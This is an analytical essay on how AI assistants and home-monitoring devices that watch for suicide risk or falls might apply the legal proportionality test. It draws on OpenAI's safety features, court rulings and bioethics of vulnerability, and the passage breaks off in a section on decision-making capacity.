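# Proportionality in AI assistance that monitors vulnerable users

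## What monitoring assistants do, and the two ways they fail

A monitoring assistant is an AI system that helps a person and also looks for signs that the person is at risk. The user might be a teenager doing homework or a widower who lives alone, and the danger might be suicide or a bad fall. A protective intervention is anything the assistant or the company running it does to prevent harm to that user, from asking a question to calling an ambulance. Some users ask for such protection, but many never do, and some refuse it. This raises the problem of proportionality, which is how intrusive an intervention may be, given the likelihood and seriousness of the harm.

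### Three kinds of system

General chatbots reach the most people. OpenAI trains ChatGPT to recognise talk of suicide and steer the user towards help, and also runs automated scans for signs of crisis. The scans are recent. According to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when disturbing conversations first spread among ChatGPT users, the company's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or distress.

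The argument for searching users' messages is that some people tell a chatbot things they tell no one else. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) concerns Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old who died by suicide after confiding her suicidal thoughts to the chatbot but not to her therapist, her parents or her best friend. Her parents knew only that she was anxious and sleeping badly.

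Monitoring older people at home relies on sensors, cameras and microphones, or on AI companions that chat with the person and report to the family. The writer Steven Blum uses a device called Sensi to keep track of his 86-year-old father from 5,000 miles away. It records coughs, toilet flushes and scraps of private conversation, according to the summary of Blum's account in *My Father Wants to Age in Place. AI Will Be Watching* (Rowlands, 2026). Blum seeks his father's consent, but it is doubtful whether a man of that age can fully grasp what he is agreeing to. About one in four American adults cares for a loved one, according to *AI is reshaping caregiving. Some see companionship, others warning signs* (Spruill, 2026), so there is clear demand for help. But the relative who installs such a device and reads its reports often does not have to live with it.

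Linked accounts combine the two arrangements by involving both a chatbot and a relative. OpenAI introduced parental controls for ChatGPT in September 2025. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) explains that a parent can link to a teenager's account with the teenager's permission, and can then receive an alert if the company's systems detect possible self-harm. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes a teen version, in which the company automatically places anyone who gives an age from 13 to 17 or whom its software estimates to be under 18. Alerts still depend on a parent having linked an account. Since May 2026, adult users have been able to name one other adult, such as a friend or caregiver, whom OpenAI may notify in a crisis, as described in OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026).

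Personal agents can act through a user's email, calendar and other accounts, so they could do more unprompted than a chatbot without such access, which can only answer in the conversation unless its maker builds a separate channel for alerts. An agent that can send email could write to the user's sister, and one that manages a calendar could book a doctor's appointment or cancel a flight. In *Combodied Agents*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose assistants that would use software, wearables, robots and human services to support a person over the long term. They want consent, uncertainty and reversibility to limit what such an assistant does, and they list excessive surveillance among the risks of existing care agents.

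### From signal to record

Most monitoring assistants follow roughly the same sequence, though some skip steps. It begins with a signal, which is anything the system can register, such as a sentence, a cough or a missed dose. Few signals have only one meaning. Ding and colleagues give the example of an older adult who misses a dose. The person may have forgotten, be confused, be suffering side effects, or have deliberately refused it, and the system registers the same missed dose in each case. A reminder suits someone who forgot, a pharmacist could help with side effects, and someone who refused may want to be left alone.

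Signals also accumulate, so a question about drug doses that seems ordinary by itself means something different after a week of despairing messages. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes how the company trained its model to connect such signals within and across conversations. Other signals come from outside the software. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, has a procedure for concerns raised by users or third parties, and considers how specific and imminent the suicide risk is.

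Next, a classifier (a program that sorts text or sensor readings into categories) scores the material, and the system raises a flag when the score passes a threshold the company has chosen. OpenAI conceded in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its classifiers sometimes underestimated the severity of a message, so content it meant to block got through. It also conceded that ChatGPT might correctly point to a suicide hotline when someone first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that its safety training should have prevented.

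OpenAI trains the model to offer a helpline number in the chat without human review, but alerts to other people get more scrutiny. For linked teen accounts, *ChatGPT’s New Parental Controls Include Notifications About Self-Harm* (Jackson, 2025) reported that the automated system passes a flagged exchange to specially trained staff. For Trusted Contact, OpenAI promises that trained people will review every notification before it goes out, and aims to do this in under an hour. Reviewers may not always keep up, though. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" falling behind as it searches through millions of messages.

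The response can come in stages. A user whose messages set off the Trusted Contact process first sees a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact, and suggestions for starting a conversation with them. If the reviewers then judge there may be a serious safety concern, OpenAI sends the contact a short message by email, text or app. The message gives the general reason and encourages the contact to check in, but doesn't include the transcript.

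Finally, the system may keep a record. OpenAI's "safety summaries" are short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which a specially trained model writes and the company keeps for a limited time. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, OpenAI scored the notes at 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. The lower accuracy score matters because a mistaken note can change how the model answers an innocent question a week later.

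### The ladder of responses

Protective interventions differ in how much they take out of the user's hands. From the lightest to the heaviest, they are:

1. **Ask.** "Are you thinking about suicide?" Or, after a thud in the hallway, "Did you fall?"
2. **Advise.** Suggest something the user can do alone, such as sleeping before making a decision.
3. **Offer a helpline,** such as the 988 crisis line in the United States or Samaritans in Britain.
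4. **Urge contact with someone,** for instance a friend or a doctor.
5. **Notify a chosen person,** whom the user named beforehand.
6. **Notify an unchosen person,** such as a relative, neighbour or clinician whom the user never named.
7. **Call emergency services,** who may send an ambulance or the police.

Escalation means moving to a stronger intervention, especially one that brings in another person, so the biggest step is from urging the user to notifying someone else. A user can ignore a helpline number without any friend or relative finding out, but if the assistant messages the user's sister, it can't undo the disclosure.

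Most of what ChatGPT does is on the lower rungs. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes ChatGPT giving users local crisis resources, encouraging them to contact professionals or loved ones, and, in the most serious cases, telling them to seek emergency help. Telling a user to call an ambulance, even urgently, is still advice, while calling one on the user's behalf belongs on the top rung. Refusing to give instructions for self-harm is not a separate rung because it can accompany any of the seven.

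The order will not suit everyone. A woman who has left a violent husband may much prefer an ambulance to a text message to her next of kin. Parents on linked accounts are also hard to place in the order. The teenager agreed to the link, so the parent is in a sense a chosen contact, but a 14-year-old whose parents ask for the link may not feel free to refuse.

### How many people are involved

The most widely used figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT's active users had conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and about 0.07% showed possible signs of an emergency related to psychosis or mania. It separately estimated that 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot.

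To produce these numbers, OpenAI wrote detailed guides to what sensitive conversations look like, reviewed the definitions with outside mental health experts, and estimated how often such conversations occurred in real use. The result is a count of signs in text, not of diagnoses, and OpenAI called it an initial analysis that might change materially. Because these conversations are so rare, small differences in method change the total a good deal.

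The shares are also easy to misuse. One person can show several kinds of risk, so adding the categories together counts some people twice. OpenAI also found indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent in 0.05% of messages, but that figure is not comparable to the 0.15% of users because it includes implicit hints, while the user figure covers only explicit signs of planning or intent. Unless the same people return every week, the share of users who have at least one such conversation in a year must be higher than the weekly share.

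In September 2026, NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* still used the October 2025 data to estimate that more than a million weekly users discuss suicide and self-harm. By then OpenAI was claiming over a billion weekly users, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*. At the October 2025 rates, about 1.5 million people a week would show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and about 700,000 would show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rates may have changed, since both the models and the users have. But if these figures are roughly right, a bad response in one out of a hundred suicide-related cases would affect about 15,000 people a week.

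### Overreach and neglect

Monitoring and intervention can reduce a person's autonomy and privacy. Autonomy is the freedom to run one's own life for one's own reasons, including in ways other people think unwise. When Blum defended his father's decision to stay at home despite the danger of falling, a friend replied, "When I'm old, I'd like the right to fall down." Privacy is control over who learns what about oneself. A person can lose either without losing the other. A hidden microphone takes away privacy even if nobody ever interferes with what the person does, and a device that locks the front door at night restricts autonomy without revealing anything about the person.

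Overreach is an intervention more intrusive than the risk, the evidence or the person's wishes justify. Suppose a man in the middle of a tax audit types "I just want this to be over", and the chatbot's operator texts his elderly mother that he may be suicidal.

Neglect is failing to act, or acting too weakly, when the risk and the evidence call for more. Suppose a 79-year-old woman tells her AI companion three mornings in a row that she is dizzy and has not eaten. Each time it suggests a glass of water, and on the fourth day a neighbour finds her on the kitchen floor.

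Real cases are rarely so clear. Clinicians who rated chatbot responses to users in distress for OpenAI agreed with one another on whether a response was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time.

Tests of the linked teen accounts point to neglect. Researchers at the Youth AI Safety Institute, part of the children's advocacy group Common Sense Media, wrote explicitly about suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen newly linked accounts, and no alert reached the parent. Alerts came only for accounts with weeks of sensitive conversation. In NPR's *ChatGPT for Teens has special safeguards* (2026), an OpenAI spokesperson objected that a link takes several hours to become active and that the researchers had not waited long enough. Tom Siegel, who runs the institute, replied that several of the accounts had been linked for longer than that and still produced no alerts.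 The dispute leaves the size of the failure uncertain. If alerts do depend on a history building up, as the institute suspects, the system probably raises fewer false alarms but misses a teenager who discloses a serious risk on the first day.

The same trade-off affects any system that acts on uncertain signs. People in danger and people who are merely fed up often write similar things, so any threshold for flagging messages will misclassify some of them. A lower threshold catches more emergencies but also flags more people who are only venting, about a tax audit for example. A higher one causes fewer false alarms but misses more people in danger. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. To find a useful share of the real cases, the company accepts that it must "tolerate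 some false positives".

Better detection can reduce both failures at once, and so can asking the man what he means. Answering takes him a few seconds and will probably settle the matter. The answer is less helpful when a person in danger denies it, and then the assistant must either bring in somebody else or hold back. Overreach can also lead to neglect later. A man whose mother has received that text may tell the chatbot less next time, and if he is in real danger by then, the system may have no signal to detect.

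## What proportionality requires

An assistant that suspects danger has to choose between stepping in and holding back. Judges have long faced a similar choice when a government restricts someone's freedom in order to protect people, and nearly all constitutional courts now settle it with some version of a four-part test. Stone Sweet and Mathews (2008), in *Proportionality Balancing and Global Constitutionalism*, describe the steps a judge takes once somebody has shown that a government measure infringes a right. Applied to a protective intervention, they are:

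1. **Legitimate aim.** The purpose is one that can justify an intrusion.
2. **Suitability.** The intervention has a rational connection to that purpose, so it has some prospect of achieving it.
3. **Necessity.** No less intrusive means would do as well.
4. **Balance.** The gain outweighs the intrusion.

An intervention must pass all four tests. If it fails on suitability or necessity, it is disproportionate however much good it might do, and the judge does not reach the weighing stage.

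The wording of the necessity step varies. In Bank Mellat, a 2013 case about British sanctions on an Iranian bank, the majority of the UK Supreme Court asked "whether a less intrusive measure could have been used" (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013). Lord Reed's version, given in *An ABC on proportionality* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013), adds "without unacceptably compromising the achievement of the objective". On his wording, a less intrusive measure can be preferable even if it works slightly less well. This matters for devices in the home, where the least intrusive option is often slightly less reliable.

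### From Prussian police to public health

The idea of proportionality took shape in eighteenth-century Germany, where "police" meant nearly everything the state did for public welfare, morals and safety. The jurist Günther Heinrich von Berg wrote that the police power may go no further than its own goals require. Carl Gottlieb Svarez, who drafted the Prussian legal code of 1794, favoured liberty more openly. He taught that the state may restrict a person's freedom only to avert a much greater hardship, and that it should leave freedom intact when the difference is not obvious.

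Courts began to enforce the necessity part in the 1880s. In 1886 the Prussian Higher Administrative Court ruled that the police could not make a landowner remove a post from the edge of his property, because lighting the post after dark would protect the public well enough.

Necessity proved too weak by itself, as two German courts showed in 1929 when they applied a law that let ordinary citizens detain fleeing suspects. In one case, a hunter had shot and wounded a trespasser who ran away. The court in Jena expressly refused to weigh the interests on each side and held the shooting lawful because the hunter had no milder way to stop the man. In the other, a motorist had driven into the path of an oncoming car to stop its driver. The court in Hamburg weighed the danger the motorist had caused against the interest in catching a wrongdoer.

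The legal scholar Rupprecht Krauss pointed out in 1953 that if necessity is the only standard, a negligible public interest can justify a severe intrusion. Peter Lerche added in 1961 that officials can make any measure look necessary by defining its purpose broadly enough.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court separated necessity from balancing in a 1958 ruling on pharmacies, and the proportionality test then spread. The European Court of Human Rights explained in 1976 that "necessary" is stricter than "useful" or "desirable" but less strict than "indispensable". In 1981 it found British laws against homosexual acts disproportionate. Canada's Supreme Court set out its own version of the test in 1986, and Lord Reed's four questions derive from that version.

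Childress, Faden and colleagues (2002), in *Public Health Ethics*, proposed similar conditions for health officials who want to override liberty or privacy. Officials should show that a policy is effective, proportionate and necessary, that it infringes as little as possible, and that they can justify it publicly to the people it affects. Other things being equal, for example, they should offer tuberculosis patients incentives to finish their treatment rather than detain them. Officials don't always have to try incentives first, but anyone who favours detention carries the burden of proof.

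*From Risk Avoidance to User Empowerment in AI Mental Health Crisis Support* (Kaveladze, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) applies the same ethics to chatbots. It recommends that a chatbot which detects signs of a crisis ask the user directly about the risk and then "respond proportionally".

### How it differs from similar standards

Several familiar standards sound like proportionality but can lead to different decisions. Take a retired teacher of 70 with a heart condition and a sharp mind, who walks alone in the hills every Sunday because he likes being out of reach. The assistant on his watch could do one of five things:

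- warn him once about walking alone;
- check on him if he is late back, and call for help if he doesn't answer;
- share his location with his wife all day;
- stream his location and heartbeat to a staffed monitoring centre;
- call mountain rescue whenever his heartbeat looks irregular.

Under the stronger versions of the precautionary principle, uncertainty about a grave and irreversible harm does not justify waiting. That favours calling mountain rescue for every irregular heartbeat, since any of them might be the start of a heart attack.

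Someone who applies the "least restrictive alternative" fixes the goal first and then picks the mildest measure that achieves it. If the goal is to get help moving within minutes of a heart attack, only the monitoring centre and the calls to mountain rescue achieve it, and the monitoring centre is milder. The teacher cannot object that the goal itself burdens him too much. The Jena court reasoned this way about the hunter, applying the necessity step without the balancing step.

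In a cost-benefit analysis, the analyst adds up everyone's gains and losses and picks the option with the largest net gain. Sharing his location would hardly burden him, and his wife would worry less every Sunday. Her relief could easily exceed his irritation, and a simple sum gives both equal weight.

A duty of care is an obligation to take reasonable steps against foreseeable harm. The company might meet this minimum with a single warning, and the duty puts little limit on how much more the company does.

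Proportionality favours checking on him when he is late. That would catch a broken ankle but leave him alone on an ordinary Sunday. Live tracking might bring help sooner, but every week it would take away the solitude he goes out for. The single warning would also pass the four steps, because they only rule out doing too much. Rejecting it as too little would require something like a duty of care. If he had collapsed twice that month, the monitoring centre might be proportionate as well.

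### The stove and the pills

An 81-year-old woman with mild memory loss lives alone. Her AI assistant notices that she has left the stove on twice and missed some of her pills. The options are to tell her, add a reminder, install an automatic shut-off, message her daughter, or install a camera.

Preventing a fire and helping her take her medicine are both legitimate aims, but a fire could kill her neighbours, while a missed pill will usually harm only her. The Federal Constitutional Court, in its *Order of the Second Senate of 8 June 2021*, drew this distinction for the compulsory treatment of psychiatric patients. A patient's autonomy extends only to the patient's own rights, not to the rights of others. So her wish to be left alone counts for more against the pill reminders than against the shut-off.

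Other aims fail at this step, such as collecting camera footage to train the company's software. Mixed motives are harder to judge. Kaveladze and colleagues, some of whom work at Microsoft, argue that certain chatbots offer users in crisis little more than a standard helpline referral because this limits the developer's liability. The referral may still help someone, but limiting the company's liability can't justify an intrusion on the user.

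The aim should also be specific. If it is "keeping her safe", even the camera begins to look necessary, which was Lerche's worry. An aim like "stopping an unattended burner from starting a fire" justifies much less monitoring.

Suitability is a low bar, but several options fail it. The stove shut-off does nothing about the pills. Telling her the next morning that a burner was on all night is too late, though telling her at the time might help. A reminder works only if she understands it and acts on it. Alzheimer Europe's *The ethical issues linked to the use of assistive technology* makes this point about devices that tell people with dementia they have left a door open. Relatives who assume the device is working may stop looking for something better. A reminder is also useless if she is refusing the pills, so the assistant should first ask her why she missed them. A camera can't turn off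 a stove, so it helps only if somebody is watching.

At the necessity step, the shut-off is preferable to both the message and a camera with somebody watching, because it acts faster than a daughter who may be in a meeting and shares no information with anyone. A spoken reminder is less intrusive than the shut-off, but the necessity step doesn't settle the choice between them. Allen and Selgelid (2017), in *Necessity and least infringement conditions in public health ethics*, show that the condition in Childress and colleagues' framework ranks only measures that work equally well. When the more intrusive measure works better, the choice depends on the balance between benefit and intrusion.

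Allen and Selgelid also object to a rule that never permits more than one measure, because several together may do more good. In this kitchen, a chime could sound first, and the power could cut out only if she doesn't respond within a few minutes.

If she is simply forgetting her pills, a reminder is enough. If somebody has to check that she takes them, a pillbox that records when its lid opens is probably as good a check as a camera and reveals far less about her, so the camera isn't necessary. Messaging her daughter becomes necessary only if reminders don't work.

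It isn't always obvious which measure is less intrusive. German law used to let doctors treat certain patients against their will only in a hospital. Gerst reports that the Constitutional Court ruled against that restriction in November 2024, in the case of a woman with schizophrenia. Her guardian wanted her to receive medication where she lived. For some patients, moving to a hospital is an extra burden. Similarly, a woman who phones her daughter every evening may mind a message less than a gadget on her stove.

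The last step is to weigh the shut-off's benefits against its harms. It may occasionally leave her with a cold pan and perhaps hurt her pride, but it could prevent a fire that kills several people, so it passes. The design still matters. Alzheimer Europe wants carers to give only the help a particular person really needs, because too much may make people lose their remaining abilities early. A device that cuts off an unattended burner lets her go on cooking, unlike one that disables the stove. If she refuses even the milder device, her capacity to make this particular decision at this time matters too.

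Whether to message the daughter depends on what the pills are for. If they are vitamins, the message isn't worth what the mother loses, which may include her daughter's confidence that she can live alone. If they prevent strokes and several reminders have failed, the message may be justified. Even then, Childress and colleagues would have it disclose only what its purpose requires, so it should not mention the stove.

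| Option | For the stove | For the pills |
|---|---|---|
| Tell her | Passes if she hears it while the burner is on; otherwise fails on suitability | Passes |
| Add a reminder | Passes, but may not be enough alone | Passes if she forgets; fails on suitability if she is refusing |
| Automatic shut-off | Passes | Fails on suitability |
| Message her daughter | Fails on necessity | Fails on necessity until reminders have failed; then fails on balance if the pills matter little |
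| Install a camera | Fails on suitability if nobody is watching, and on necessity if somebody is | Fails on necessity |

### Objections to the test

Critics mostly attack the balancing step, arguing that safety and liberty share no common scale, so nobody can tell how much of one outweighs how much of the other. *How to Compare the Length of Lines to the Weight of Stones* (2013) discusses a remark by the American judge Antonin Scalia, who likened balancing to judging "whether a particular line is longer than a particular rock is heavy". The objection is hard to dismiss because Krauss defined proportionality as a relation between quantities that people can compare on a common scale.

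Many cases can be settled without balancing, which partly answers the objection. The camera failed the test because other devices did its job, and seeing that doesn't require weighing safety against privacy. Where balancing is unavoidable, a rough ranking may be enough. The German legal theorist Robert Alexy, probably the best-known defender of balancing, grades the intrusion and the gain separately as light, moderate or serious. A cold pan is a light loss and a fire in a block of flats is a serious one, so the two can be compared without a common unit.

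Alexy's method helps less when the stakes on both sides are serious. Suppose that only a camera could make sure the woman takes a drug that keeps her alive. The safety and the privacy are both hers, whereas courts usually weigh one person's right against other people's interests. If she can say which matters more to her, her answer is better evidence than an outsider's ranking. Her answer won't settle the stove case, because she can't speak for the neighbours.

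A related complaint is that the test can justify anything. The philosopher Jürgen Habermas is among those who call balancing arbitrary, and some legal scholars see it as a way for judges to pass off political decisions as law. In *Balancing and Judicial Self-Empowerment*, Petersen (2014) answers these critics with the record of the German Constitutional Court, the first court to review laws with this test. For its first two and a half decades, the court was very reluctant to rely on balancing when it struck down a law. It began to do so regularly only in the late 1970s, once its position was secure. Petersen concludes that courts need power before they can rely on balancing, rather than gaining power from it. A weak court that relied on such a contested method would lose the respect of legal scholars and eventually of the public.

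That defence is weaker for AI companies, because scholars read and criticise a court's judgments, but hardly anyone outside a company can see why its assistant did or didn't send a message. A formula won't solve the problem either. Childress and colleagues doubt that any algorithm could resolve all conflicts between such values, and Stone Sweet and Mathews accept that the procedure doesn't dictate correct answers.

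A company can still limit its own discretion by making commitments in advance. It could publish the aim of each intervention, the milder options it considered and the signs that trigger it, which would partly provide the public justification that Childress and colleagues ask for. It could also adopt Svarez's rule and leave people alone unless the case for intervening is clearly stronger. But for a user who may be suicidal, that rule probably gives too much weight to liberty, because most interventions can be reversed and a death can't.

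Another objection is that lawyers developed the proportionality test to restrain states, not companies or a daughter worried about her mother. A customer can delete an app much more easily than a citizen can leave a country, and the daughter is not exercising police power.

But German law has long applied similar limits to private people, including the hunter and the motorist in 1929. Section 228 of the German Civil Code lets a person damage someone else's property to ward off a danger it causes, provided the damage is not out of proportion to the danger. In 1958 the Constitutional Court held that constitutional rights also influence private law.

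None of this binds an American software company, but the moral argument doesn't depend on German law. Childress and colleagues observe that private groups often have more freedom to act than governments because they don't have to justify themselves to the whole political community, but they still owe people respect for their autonomy and privacy. It seems reasonable to make the standard stricter as power grows. A company that scans the messages of a billion people has power closer to a state's, so it should meet a stricter standard than a daughter who visits her mother on Sundays. The daughter may have a good deal of power too, if she can decide whether her mother keeps the flat. She needn't write out the four steps before she buys a camera, but she should be able to explain why a phone call wouldn't be enough.

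### Watching and acting

Monitoring users and acting on what it reveals are separate intrusions that affect different groups of people. Everyone monitored loses some privacy, but only the few whom the system flags risk an unwanted call. If OpenAI's 2025 estimate still holds, a week's scan of all ChatGPT users covers roughly 670 people for each one who shows explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

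Germany's Federal Constitutional Court assesses the disclosure of data and access to it separately. Its *Legal provisions on providing and obtaining information on subscriber data are unconstitutional* (2020) concerns laws that let the security authorities obtain customers' details from phone and internet companies. The court compared the exchange to a double door. One law must justify the company's handing over the data, and another provision must justify the authorities' access to it. Each must be proportionate in its own right.

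The Federal Constitutional Court applied the same reasoning to software in *Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023). Police in Hesse were using a platform called hessenDATA thousands of times a year to search and link records they already held. The court ruled that automated analysis of stored data is a separate interference because it can produce knowledge about a person that could not be obtained otherwise. It found that preventing serious crime was a legitimate purpose, that the analysis was suitable, and that no milder method would have been equally effective. But the laws failed the balancing test because they allowed almost unlimited analysis without requiring an identifiable danger. The court also held that a higher margin of error makes the analysis more intrusive. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant's monitoring is more intrusive if its classifier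 often mistakes a bad mood for a crisis.

In *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom* (2021), a case about the British government's bulk interception of communications, the European Court of Human Rights called for "end-to-end safeguards" covering the whole process. The Information Law and Policy Centre's *Not So Grand* (2021) explains that the court divided this process into four stages: retaining the data, searching it automatically, having analysts examine it, and keeping or sharing the results. The intrusion grows from one stage to the next, but the court no longer treated access to the data as a separate interference.

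An assistant's monitoring and its alerts are better judged by separate proportionality tests, because either can be justified without the other. A family that hides a microphone in a grandfather's bedroom has wronged him, but if they hear him fall and cry out, they should still call an ambulance. A sensor on his stove may be acceptable even if messaging his daughter about every burnt pan is not. If a company applied one test to both, a few dramatic rescues could seem to justify scanning every user and sending every alert.

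The Strasbourg judges are right, though, that the stages depend on one another. Monitoring is suitable only if somebody can act usefully on what it reveals. A company that scans for suicidal messages but never responds to them intrudes on its users without protecting them. Stronger interventions also require stronger evidence, so a weak signal may justify asking the user a question but not calling the police.

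Storing monitoring data needs a separate justification from collecting it. An automatic stove shut-off, for example, can work without keeping records. If it logs each time a woman leaves the stove on, her daughter, a doctor or an insurer may later ask to see the log.

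## Vulnerability, capacity and the case for overriding a refusal

Suppose the 81-year-old woman with the stove has decided to stop taking her pills, rather than forgotten them. A vulnerable person is more exposed to harm than most people, or less able to fend it off, but may still have capacity, the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. A man waiting for heart surgery, for example, is very vulnerable and usually has capacity. The woman's daughter may think that her mother's age and memory loss make her vulnerable and that this is reason enough to overrule her, but vulnerability alone doesn't show that she can't decide for herself.

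### Groups, layers and situations

The Belmont Report, which set out ethical principles for American medical research in 1979, treated vulnerability as a feature of groups, such as racial minorities, poor people, the very sick and people living in institutions. *Why bioethics needs a concept of vulnerability* (Rogers, Mackenzie and Dodds, 2012) reviews the criticisms of such lists. Researchers who equate vulnerability with being unable to consent overlook other dangers, such as a badly designed trial. But the lists keep growing until they include nearly everyone and no longer show who needs help.

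Listing a group as vulnerable can also harm its members. *Shared decision making in mental health* describes how the label leads people to see anyone with a mental illness as incapable of making decisions. Langmann (2023) points out that Covid-19 vaccine trials included too few older people, who stood to gain most from the vaccines. Langmann argues that older adults become a vulnerable group mainly because of ageism. That is hard to accept for falls or dementia, which become more common with age however well society treats old people. But the risks differ so much from one 80-year-old to another that age alone is a poor reason to monitor someone.

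Luna (2014), in *‘Vulnerability’, an Interesting Concept for Public Health*, identifies separate layers of vulnerability among older people in Latin America instead of labelling everyone over a certain age as vulnerable. *Vulnerability in the Context of Migration* repeats an earlier example of Luna's, in which a woman isn't vulnerable simply because she is a woman, but becomes vulnerable in a country that restricts reproductive rights, and more so if she is also poor and can't read.

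Layers of vulnerability can be removed one at a time, which makes the idea practical. For a deaf widower who lives alone and can't work his new phone, a hearing aid and a simpler phone would remove two layers without anybody monitoring him. Some layers also lead to others. If he lost his driving licence, he might become isolated, and then nobody would notice if he stopped eating. Weßel, Kainradl and Langmann (2025) explain in *Intersectional perspectives on vulnerability* that Luna judges each layer by how harmful it is and how likely the harm is to occur.

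Rogers and colleagues sort vulnerability by its source. Inherent vulnerability comes from having a body and needing other people, and it varies with age and health. Situational vulnerability comes from circumstances. A family whose house has flooded may recover within weeks if they are insured and live in a rich country, but may never recover if they live in a poor country and get no help. Pathogenic vulnerability comes from abusive relationships, unjust institutions, or attempts at protection that make matters worse. Weßel and colleagues consider these categories too rigid, because vulnerabilities overlap and change. The pathogenic category is still useful to anyone designing an assistant, because the assistant may add to the danger.

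Both approaches misclassify people. A list of vulnerable groups would include the 70-year-old teacher who walks in the hills, but not a 45-year-old surgeon whose marriage has just ended and who is drinking heavily and sleeping three hours a night. An assistant that judges by situation would notice the surgeon if she talked about her problems, but it might also flag a novelist researching a suicide. It would also miss a 78-year-old farmer who has barely eaten since his wife died and tells everyone he is fine. His age and bereavement would have been good reasons to ask him again.

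### How protection can make people more vulnerable

Rogers and colleagues illustrate pathogenic vulnerability with a case from Australia. In 2007 an official inquiry reported on the sexual abuse of children in remote Aboriginal communities in the Northern Territory, and stressed that local people should take part in the response. The federal government instead declared an emergency, restricted how Aboriginal families could spend their welfare payments, sent in more police, and suspended parts of the Racial Discrimination Act.

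Some communities welcomed some of these measures. But according to Rogers and colleagues, the intervention exposed Aboriginal people to more legal penalties and more intrusion into their homes than other Australians faced, often with little evidence that this reduced abuse. The government's own review board found that people's anger at the intervention made it less effective.

Attempts to help a vulnerable person can make them more vulnerable. Langmann describes a hospital patient who is already vulnerable because she is ill and depends on the staff. If staff or relatives then make her treatment decisions for her, even with good intentions, she also loses control. A monitoring assistant could have a similar effect at home. If a father's children visit less because they think the sensors will catch any problem, they are less likely to notice one that the sensors can't detect.

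None of this justifies leaving vulnerable people alone. The political philosopher Robert Goodin holds that the more a person's interests depend on someone else's actions, the greater that other party's duty to protect them. On this view, if a lonely man talks only to a company's AI companion, the company has a strong duty to protect him, whether or not it meant to take on that role. Rogers and colleagues accept much of this, but object that a duty only to protect encourages paternalism. They want protection to strengthen a person's ability to run their own life wherever possible.

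### Vulnerable users of chatbots

*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) applies the situational account to chatbots that talk like people. Its example is a 78-year-old user who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. Rules for old, ill and isolated users might all apply to this person and might conflict. A system that always follows the strictest rule accumulates restrictions, and one that follows the first matching rule is arbitrary.

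They would have the assistant consider the user's condition, the subject of the conversation, how the relationship is developing and the product's design. They describe five kinds of vulnerable situation: physical danger or illness, emotional strain, exposure to false beliefs, loss of control over decisions, and attachment to the chatbot. Belonging to a vulnerable group still matters, but only as a reason for extra caution at the start. Considering group membership is indispensable for children, because growing up with a chatbot may shape what they expect of relationships even if no single conversation looks wrong.

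Within the physical category, Xu and colleagues separate immediate danger from a lasting burden such as disability or chronic pain. When someone's life is at risk, the chatbot should interrupt the conversation, state the urgency plainly and explain how to get emergency help, since a soothing reply can delay a call for an ambulance. For a lasting burden, they rule out "default crisis routing". A woman who has had back pain for twelve years and writes "I'm so tired of this" probably wants help with the pain, or sympathy. If she gets a crisis number every time, she may stop mentioning it. But chronic pain can make people suicidal, so the chatbot can't rely on the topic alone and will sometimes have to ask her.

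The framework's four safeguards are that the assistant should infer no more about the user than it needs, let its assessments expire, allow the user to dispute them, and prefer mild, reversible interventions. Xu and colleagues also want the assistant to notice a growing attachment, but this conflicts with letting assessments expire, because attachment shows only across many conversations. One possible compromise is to keep notes that the company deletes after a set time, like OpenAI's safety summaries. Xu and colleagues concede that current systems can't reliably do what the framework requires.

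In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), from Anthropic, the University of Toronto and ACS Research Group, used AI models to rate 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About one conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 300,000 such conversations daily. OpenAI's figure of 0.15% for suicidal planning or intent isn't comparable, since it counts users per week rather than conversations.

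The researchers also grouped more than 31,000 conversations that showed moderate or severe vulnerability. Isolation and relationship trouble were the most common causes, and mental health problems were also very common. Most of these users had some support from other people, though with gaps, and most showed no explicit sign of self-harm, so a suicide helpline would be the wrong answer for many of them.

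The ratings are rough. The AI's score fell within one level of a human rater's more than 95% of the time, but the scale has only four levels, and one level separates moderate from severe. The AI also rated each conversation on its own, so a user's decline over several weeks would not show. In a separate sample of conversations that users had given a thumbs up or down, signs of vulnerability became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers couldn't tell whether users were in more trouble, were more willing to talk about it, or were a different group of people.

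A bigger difficulty is that the scale combines distress with poor judgement. Its top level is "extreme vulnerability with severely compromised capacity", with acute crisis and imminent danger as examples. But a woman who is planning to leave a violent husband tonight may be in great danger and thinking clearly. So the figure of one in 300 doesn't show how many users are unable to decide for themselves. Sharma and colleagues argue that in an acute crisis the user's immediate safety should come before empowerment. That may be right, but it needs a separate argument, because people in danger may still be capable of making their own decisions.

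### What capacity is

Capacity is specific to each decision. A man with dementia may be able to choose where to spend Christmas but not whether to sell his house. Capacity can also change over time. An infection can leave an old woman confused on Tuesday, and by Friday she may be thinking clearly again.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity* describes a common division of capacity into four abilities. For the woman who refuses her pills, they would be:

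- **understanding** that the pills lower the risk of a stroke;
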